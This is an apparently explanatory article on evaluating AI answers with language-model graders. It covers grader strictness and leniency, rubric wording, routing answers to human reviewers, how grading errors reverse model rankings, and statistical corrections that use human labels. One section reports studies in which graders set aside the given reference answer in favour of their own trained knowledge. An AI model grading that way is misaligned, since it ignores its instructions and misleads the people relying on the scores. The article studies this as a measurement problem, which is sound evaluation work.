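Claude 3.5 Sonnet was stricter than the human grader in the climate test. It called 41.8% of the answers correct, compared with 52.7% for the human grader. It marked down 54 correct answers and marked up 18 that were incomplete or incorrect.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, found a much larger gap. They trained a model to write research plans and checked the plans against short lists of requirements, such as that a proposed system must be fully automated. Three experts judged the plans for each of 100 research goals, as did GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model agreed 89% to 98% of the time when most of the experts said that a plan failed a requirement, but only 22% to 49% of the time when most of them said that the plan met it.

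Goel and colleagues think the models were probably stricter than the experts because the two treated partly met requirements differently. There was no label for partial fulfilment, and the experts generally accepted a requirement if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. The models had to list any violations of seven general guidelines, such as giving a specific solution or avoiding needless cost, and a single violation meant the requirement was not met. Much of the strictness may therefore have come from the instructions rather than the models.

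A majority vote among the three models didn't help. On plans from the trained model, the vote matched the experts' majority on 45% of requirements, while Gemini alone matched it on 53%. Voting removes errors that graders make independently, but these graders were all too strict.

Santos, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *BLUEX v2*, found the opposite tendency. Their test uses written questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. Sabiá-4, a Brazilian language model, turned each official answer into a list of yes-or-no criteria and graded the responses against them. For example, on a question about what the molecule ATP does in muscle contraction, a response that mentions energy and names the two proteins involved, but doesn't explain how they separate, meets two of the three criteria and scores 6.67 out of 10.

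Two people checked 200 of these verdicts. They agreed with each other on 94.5%, and Sabiá-4 agreed with one of them on 89.5% and the other on 87.0%. Its most common error was to accept a criterion that the people rejected. Agreement might be lower on new questions, because the check covered responses to only 11 sub-questions and Santos and colleagues had already revised the grading prompt several times after studying disagreements with human annotations. Sabiá-4 was also one of the 21 models tested. The researchers saw no sign that it favoured any family of models, but their check included only five.

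Mankour and colleagues call their grader's strictness desirable because false acceptances would inflate scores, while Santos and colleagues call their grader's leniency preferable for a test that ranks models. Neither argument is strong, because false rejections distort scores as much as false acceptances do, and the accuracy of a ranking depends on whether the errors fall equally on all models.

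The prompt can make a grader more lenient or stricter. Goel and colleagues found that the smaller models they could run themselves were often too lenient. Telling the grader to list a plan's weaknesses before judging it made it stricter and brought its judgements closer to Claude Sonnet 4's. But Claude Sonnet 4 accepted only about a third of the requirements that the experts accepted, so closer agreement with it was not necessarily an improvement. It is safer to check a grader against a sample of answers that people have labelled under the same written rules.

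### When the grader disagrees with the reference

A grader is supposed to compare the candidate answer with the reference, even when the reference is false. To test whether language models do this, Lee and colleagues replaced reference answers with false ones. For a question about the best goalkeeper, for instance, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with either another real goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or an unrelated person, Joyce John II. They wrote one candidate answer to match each reference and had 13 language models grade every combination of candidate and reference.

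Under the false reference, the candidate that names Joyce John II is correct and the one that names Buffon is incorrect. The task is trivial for anyone who follows the instructions. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when the false reference replaced the original. Each range covers four sets of questions.

| Grader | Unrelated replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
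| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.5 to 59.8 | 0.2 to 13.2 |
| GPT-4o | 27.1 to 48.7 | 8.4 to 22.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 13.0 to 49.3 | 1.4 to 19.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 1.9 to 13.8 | 0 to 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 0.4 to 2.8 | 0 to 1.3 |

Accuracy fell most on science questions, where GPT-4o went from 98.5% to 49.8%. Half of the candidate answers matched the reference, so a grader that rejected every answer would have scored 50%. Llama fell to 36.2%, so it must have accepted at least 28% of the candidate answers that contradicted the reference.

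Further tests suggest that the graders were relying on what they had learned in training. The fall almost disappeared when the replacement was the grader's own answer to the question. It was larger when the replacement was a famous person rather than an obscure one, and smaller for facts that change quickly, about which a model is likely to be less certain.

Lee and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation of language models as graders, and found that larger models were not reliably better. Their results are more encouraging, though. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points, and the thinking version of Qwen3-30B lost far less than the ordinary version. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step was not a substitute for using a thinking model. It reduced the loss for plausible replacements, but increased it from 48.7 to 66.2 points for unrelated replacements on the science questions. Firmer instructions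 to follow the reference reduced that loss to 34.1 points.

Few real tests have references as absurd as Joyce John II, so the plausible replacements are a better guide to ordinary grading. They resemble references that are out of date or that correct a common misconception. A grader with the same misconception may reject a correct answer and accept one that repeats the mistake. These grading errors would be most common on hard questions, which language models tend to get wrong. The experiment had no "partially correct" label, so it doesn't show whether graders would choose one when the reference conflicts with their own answer.

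### What improves the grading?

#### One prompt or many

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, compared five ways of setting up a grader. The simplest, one prompt with the whole rubric, reduced the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. Splitting the rubric into separate criteria did consistently worse than simpler methods, as did two methods that used a model or a program to improve the prompt. Listing the items to check within a single prompt sometimes helped with small models or long rubrics.

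That study used essays, long biology answers, multi-step biology tasks and attempts to make chatbots produce harmful text, none of which had a reference answer. A grader who scores the parts of an essay separately can miss whether the whole is persuasive. A grader who checks the date and place of a treaty separately misses much less, so the result may not carry over to factual answers.

Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to score each criterion in a separate request. *Agreement Without Alignment* cites work by Huynh and colleagues in which separate requests tended to improve agreement with people. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues used separate requests throughout and still found the drop on mixed answers. Their method takes ten times as many requests as asking for one overall label, and grading 304 answers with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 cost about $1,000.

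#### Clearer wording

When several graders disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear. *Agreement Without Alignment* bases a procedure on this idea. Five models from three companies, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, first graded a small set of items. Opus 5.5 then rewrote the criteria they disagreed on most, adding examples where it could. Nobody looked at human labels until the end.

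On summaries of news articles, the new wording raised agreement among the five graders by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of graders. Rewriting criteria that had not been singled out for disagreement had very little effect. But agreement with human experts didn't improve (estimated change −0.007, 95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

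For example, five model graders might disagree on whether the Versailles answer needs to name the Hall of Mirrors. Rewriting the rubric to require it will make their grades match, even if every human grader considers the room optional. Disagreement among models can show where a rubric is unclear, but a person still has to decide what it should require.

*ResearchRubrics* tested two other changes to the wording. Adding short examples to each criterion raised agreement with people by 1 to 4 percentage points, while having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by 15 to 22 points. There was no such drop when Opus 5.5 rewrote whole rubrics in the later study, perhaps because it was told not to add requirements.

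#### Sending some answers to people

Gurin Schleifer and colleagues suggest letting the model handle answers that it finds clearly right or clearly wrong and sending the rest to a person. The climate data allow a rough test of this. Suppose a person reviews some of Claude's verdicts and gives the same labels as before:

| Answers reviewed | Share of all answers | Final labels that match the person's |
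|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 69% |
| Those Claude called incomplete | 20% | 82% |
| Those Claude called incomplete or incorrect | 58% | 95% |

Reviewing only the answers that Claude marked partially correct is efficient, because 42 of those 66 verdicts were wrong. But it would miss 39 of the 63 answers that the person considered partially correct, because Claude marked 25 of them incorrect and 14 correct.

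A test builder could instead send out the answers whose labels seem uncertain, such as those whose label changes when the model grades them again. How well this works depends on the model and its settings. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, disagreement between repeated runs on the news summaries ranged from almost none for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.246 for GPT-6 Luna. Haiku ran at a setting that removes most of the randomness from its output, so its consistency is little evidence that its labels were correct. Repeated grading also can't reveal that a model is consistently too strict or relies on its own knowledge over the reference.

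People therefore need to check some of the confident verdicts too, and whether the grader tends to be strict or lenient suggests which ones. In the climate test, 34% of Claude's "incorrect" verdicts were wrong, compared with 13% of its "correct" ones, so a reviewer with limited time should spend more of it on the "incorrect" verdicts. With a lenient grader such as Sabiá-4, the "correct" verdicts would need more attention.

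## How do grading errors distort the overall score?

The effect of grading errors on a model's score depends on the model's mix of fully correct, partially correct and incorrect answers. A grader can therefore favour one model over another even if it applies the rubric the same way to both.

### A tie that looks like a lead

Suppose a grader labels answers at these rates, whichever model wrote them:

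| True label | Marked fully correct | Marked partially correct | Marked incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Partially correct | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Incorrect | 0% | 10% | 90% |

The rates are invented, but language models often have the most trouble with partially correct answers. Model A's answers are 60% fully correct, 10% partially correct and 30% incorrect, while Model B's are 50%, 30% and 20%. With half credit for partially correct answers, both models score 65.

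Multiplying A's true shares by the grader's rates gives the shares that the grader reports:

- Fully correct: 0.95 × 60 + 0.40 × 10 = 61
- Partially correct: 0.05 × 60 + 0.60 × 10 + 0.10 × 30 = 12
- Incorrect: 0.90 × 30 = 27

A's reported score is 61 + 6 = 67.0. The same calculation for B gives 59.5, 22.5 and 18, for a score of 70.75.

The errors don't cancel because they aren't the same size for each label. On average, this grader gives a fully correct answer 0.975 points instead of 1, a partially correct one 0.70 instead of 0.50, and an incorrect one 0.05 instead of 0. If f, p and i are the true percentages, the error in the score is

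error = −0.025f + 0.20p + 0.05i

This is 2.0 points for A and 5.75 for B. B's extra partially correct answers add 4 points, and the other differences between the two subtract 0.25.

Other weights give different distortions:

| Partial-credit weight | True score, A | True score, B | Reported score, A | Reported score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict) | 60 | 50 | 61 | 59.5 |
| 0.3 | 63 | 59 | 64.6 | 66.25 |
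| 0.5 (half credit) | 65 | 65 | 67 | 70.75 |
| 1 (lenient) | 70 | 80 | 73 | 82 |

The true crossing weight is 0.50, but the one calculated from the reported labels is 0.14. At any weight between the two, the grader ranks the wrong model first. In general, the order reverses when the difference between the two models' errors favours the weaker model by more than the stronger model's true lead. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) derives this condition for scores after an attempted correction.

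Grading more answers doesn't correct this error. With 2,000 answers from each model, B's false lead of 3.75 points has a standard error of about 1.3 points from sampling alone, so it would be statistically significant on an ordinary test. More answers would shrink the standard error and make the false lead look even more certain.

High agreement with people does not prevent distortion either. On an equal mix of answers from A and B, this grader gives the true label 87% of the time, and its linearly weighted kappa is 0.84, which many researchers would call almost perfect. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons between equally good systems and counted how often a test reported a difference. On rating scales, these false alarms were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a grader's remaining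 bias is easier to detect when it has little random noise, so the test reports that bias as a difference between systems. With two labels, higher kappa reduced the risk, but the false alarm rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81, compared with the intended 5%.

### Why three labels are harder than two

We could calculate the error above because we knew the grader's rates. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, asked when the true ranking can be recovered from a grader's labels if those rates are unknown. They assumed an unlimited supply of answers, which eliminates sampling error.

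With two labels, correct and incorrect, one grader is enough to rank models in the right order if it makes each kind of mistake at the same rate for every model and is less likely to reject a correct answer than an incorrect one. If graders may also treat their own answers differently from other models' answers, recovering the ranking takes at least two graders and four models. With three or more labels, these conditions no longer guarantee the right order, even with more graders.

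Scores with two labels can be pictured as points on a line, and scores with three labels as points in a triangle. With two labels, a model's position on the line is the share of its answers that the grader accepts. A model that was always wrong would mark one end of a segment of that line and a model that was always right would mark the other, with every real model between them in order of true accuracy. We can rank the models without knowing where the ends are, because moving them doesn't change the order.

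With three labels, the line segment becomes a triangle. Its corners are the positions of three imaginary models: one whose answers are all fully correct, one whose answers are all partially correct, and one whose answers are all incorrect. A real model's position relative to the corners gives its true mix of labels. If we don't know where the corners are, we can draw different triangles around the same two models, and which model ranks higher depends on the triangle we draw.

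The worked example illustrates this. Each row below assumes a different grader, but all three would report the same labels: 61/12/27 for A and 59.5/22.5/18 for B.

| Grader | True labels, A | True labels, B | True half-credit scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 61 / 12 / 27 | 59.5 / 22.5 / 18 | B leads, 70.75 to 67 |
| Has the rates given earlier | 60 / 10 / 30 | 50 / 30 / 20 | Tie at 65 |
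| Marks half of all partially correct answers fully correct, with no other mistakes | 49 / 24 / 27 | 37 / 45 / 18 | A leads, 61 to 59.5 |

Without some human labels or a good guess about the grader, nothing in the reported labels tells us which row is right.

The result for two labels may not hold if we merge two of the three, because merging can break the condition that mistakes happen at the same rate for every model. Suppose we count partially correct answers as incorrect. Of every 100 answers, 40 of A's and 50 of B's are then incorrect, and the original grader wrongly accepts 4 of A's (10%) and 12 of B's (24%). It looks more lenient towards B only because more of B's flawed answers are partially correct. This is why A's 10-point lead under strict scoring shrinks to 1.5. Merging "partially correct" with "fully correct" would be safe with this grader, because it accepts all of those answers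 and 10% of the incorrect ones for both models.

#### What happened on real tests

The result for three labels shows that a ranking can be impossible to recover, but it doesn't show that this happens often. To test how much it matters in practice, Vossler and colleagues estimated rankings on five tests, then gradually relaxed the assumption that graders treat every model alike. On three tests, the new rankings had correlations above 0.95 with the original ones. The correlation fell to 0.86 on Omni-MATH, which has competition mathematics problems with the labels correct, partial credit and incorrect, and to 0.77 on MMLU Pro.

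The number of labels doesn't fully explain which tests were stable, since MMLU Pro had only right and wrong answers while two of the stable tests used longer rating scales. The spacing between models' scores also matters. Scores were far apart on MTBench, one of the stable tests, but close together on Omni-MATH, where small changes in the assumed grader could reorder the models.

Ignoring uncertainty about the grader's quality also made the rankings look too certain. On Omni-MATH, 95% intervals that allowed only for sampling error contained the true rank for 37% of the models. Intervals that also allowed for unknown grader quality were wider and contained the true rank for 74%, still well short of 95%. The "true" ranks came from a language model that had seen the reference answers.

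The main experiments on Omni-MATH and MMLU Pro used GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku as graders, chosen because they were imperfect, and gave them no reference answers. A current model with a reference answer should make fewer mistakes, though close rankings would still need care.

### Correcting the score with human labels

A test builder can have people label a sample of the graded answers, use those labels to estimate the grader's errors, and remove the errors' average effect from the score.

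#### Inverting the confusion matrix

One method works backwards from the reported shares to the true ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set it out mainly for two labels. If the grader accepts a share q₁ of correct answers and rejects a share q₀ of incorrect ones, then

true accuracy = (reported accuracy + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For a grader with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a reported accuracy of 60% corresponds to a true accuracy of 0.3/0.6, or 50%. Without the correction, this grader's reported accuracy is too high when the true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above 75%.

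With three labels, the test builder solves a set of equations instead. In the worked example, the grader marked 27% of A's answers incorrect. It does this to 90% of incorrect answers and to no others, so the true share is 27/0.9, or 30%. The other 70% are fully or partially correct. If p of them are partially correct, then

0.95 × (70 − p) + 0.40 × p = 61

The solution is p = 10, which leaves 60% fully correct and a score of 65. The same steps recover 50/30/20 for B.

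This recovery is exact only if the rates are known exactly. A random sample of 100 answers from A would contain only about 10 partially correct ones, so an estimate of how often the grader marks such answers fully correct would have a standard error of about 15 points. If the estimate came out at 55% instead of 40%, the corrected scores would be 63.1 for A and 59.4 for B. The correction would then turn B's 3.75-point lead into a lead of the same size for A.

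Lee and colleagues found a milder version of the problem when they simulated 1,000 items with six labels and used 200 others to estimate the matrix. For a label that truly applied to 250 items, the simulated grader assigned it to 312 on average, and the correction lowered that figure to 265. This removed most of the bias but made the standard error about five times as large. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare labels or restricting which mistakes the matrix allows, although merging can cause the problem described above.

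#### Adding the average difference

A simpler method is to find out how far the grader's scores are from people's, on average, and adjust for the difference. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the two-label formula, and it works the same way with half credit:

corrected score = average grader score + average of (human score − grader score)

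The first average covers the large set that only the grader has labelled, and the second covers the sample that people have labelled too. Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen answers from each model, and the grader's mistakes occur exactly at the expected rates:

| Grader's mistake | Human minus grader | Answers from A | Answers from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct marked partially correct | +0.5 | 6 | 5 |
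| Partially correct marked fully correct | −0.5 | 8 | 24 |
| Incorrect marked partially correct | −0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Sum of differences | | −4 | −11.5 |

Dividing by 200 gives an average difference of −2.0 percentage points for A and −5.75 for B. The corrected scores are 67.0 − 2.0 = 65.0 for A and 70.75 − 5.75 = 65.0 for B, which removes B's false lead.

The grader's labels still make the estimate of A's score more precise. Using only the 200 human labels, the score would have a standard error of 3.2 points. If the grader has labelled another 2,000 answers, the corrected score has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The corrected score is the grader's average score on the 2,000 answers plus the average human-minus-grader difference on the 200, and the squared standard errors of these two averages add. The differences contribute little error because most of them are zero, so they vary much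 less than the scores themselves.

Even so, the difference between the corrected scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points, assuming the two samples are independent. With 30 human labels per model, the standard error would be nearly 5 points. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels and sets a minimum of 15. Thirty labels may be enough to detect a large difference, but they can't separate two models a few points apart.

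#### One sample for all models, or one each?

Correcting by the average difference requires a separate human-labelled sample for each model, because the difference depends on the model's mix of answers. For example, applying A's correction of −2.0 to B would leave B at 68.75. Inversion can use one sample for every model if the grader's rates are the same for all of them, even when the sample and the test have different shares of correct answers.

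*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed this advantage in a separate test, and also found that inversion used human labels less efficiently than the paper's own calibration method. Similarly, Chen and colleagues proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than inversion in large samples, provided there are only two possible labels and people label a random selection of the answers.

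Equal rates are a risky assumption, as Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows with multiple-choice biology questions, where the right answers are known. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The grader, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma's answers, and the estimates of Gemma's lead were as follows:

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
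|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Inversion, one shared sample | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Inversion, a sample for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Refined prediction-powered inference, a sample for each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Correcting with a shared sample produced a larger error than not correcting. Separate samples removed the confident wrong answer, but inversion then gave an interval too wide to be useful. Inversion divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, so small errors in the estimated rates became large errors in the result. The refined method, which gives the grader's labels less weight when they are less informative, put the right model ahead but still overstated its lead.

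A check for unequal grading error rates can miss differences that matter. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost tied, and the check showed no clear difference in how well Mistral Large graded them. Inversion with a shared sample still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Separate samples and prediction-powered inference seem safer for comparing models, and their main drawback is the cost of the extra human labels.

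A grader's error rates can differ between models even if it doesn't know which model wrote an answer. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of programs that carry out tasks on the web, in which one grader recognised 84% of successes among the shortest records but only 18% among the longest. A model that writes longer answers could lose points in the same way. When Ameur and colleagues simulated four such programs, a correction that used one fixed set of error rates for all four never ranked them all correctly in 250 attempts. Corrections based on random human checks of each program's output kept the average error below 0.3 percentage points.

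#### Problems with the human sample

Random selection matters because a sample of unusual answers gives the wrong average difference. For example, if people label only the answers on which several graders disagree, they will find a higher error rate than the grader has overall. Arawjo also warns against adjusting the grading prompt on the same answers used to calculate the correction. The grader would then be more accurate on those answers than on the rest, so the correction would be too small.

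The human labels may also be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the correction then makes the score match the one the labelers would have given, rather than the true score. In the cervical-screening study, one specialist's labels gave a half-credit score 3.1 points higher than the other's, so a corrected score could differ by about that much depending on who labeled the sample. Having two people label the sample at least shows how large this effect might be.

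### What a report needs to include

A single accuracy figure is not enough for a reader to check any of this. To recalculate the score, a reader needs:

- **The share of each label for each model.** These should include refusals and broken references, with a note on whether they count toward the total. A reader can then apply another weight and find the crossing weight.
- **The partial-credit weight**, and the penalty for errors if there is one.
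- **The full rubric and grading prompt, with any examples.** In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), changing the balance of accepted and rejected examples in the prompt raised measured accuracy on one test by 26.8 points, although the answers stayed the same.
- **The grader's exact version and settings, and the rule for replies that a program can't read.** Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that replacing a small grader with a larger one from the same family raised its accuracy on one test from 46% to 62%. In their experiment with graders that debated each other, the program recorded "A" when it couldn't read a first-round verdict. It didn't log how often this happened, so they couldn't tell how much of the change in verdicts came from the debate.
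- **A confusion matrix for each model**, with an account of who labelled the sample and how they chose the answers.

The report should also state whether the published score is corrected, by which method, and what the correction assumes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a useful example. It publishes the grader's confusion matrix for 164 pairs of review comments and uses it to correct the results for 65,704 pairs. It also reports that the 164 pairs included none of one type, so the error rates for that type are an untested assumption.

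The confusion matrix should contain counts rather than percentages. If readers know only that the grader marked 40% of partially correct answers as fully correct, they can't tell whether that was 4 answers out of 10 or 400 out of 1,000, or work out how uncertain the corrected score is. With counts from a random sample of each model's answers, they can apply either correction at any weight.
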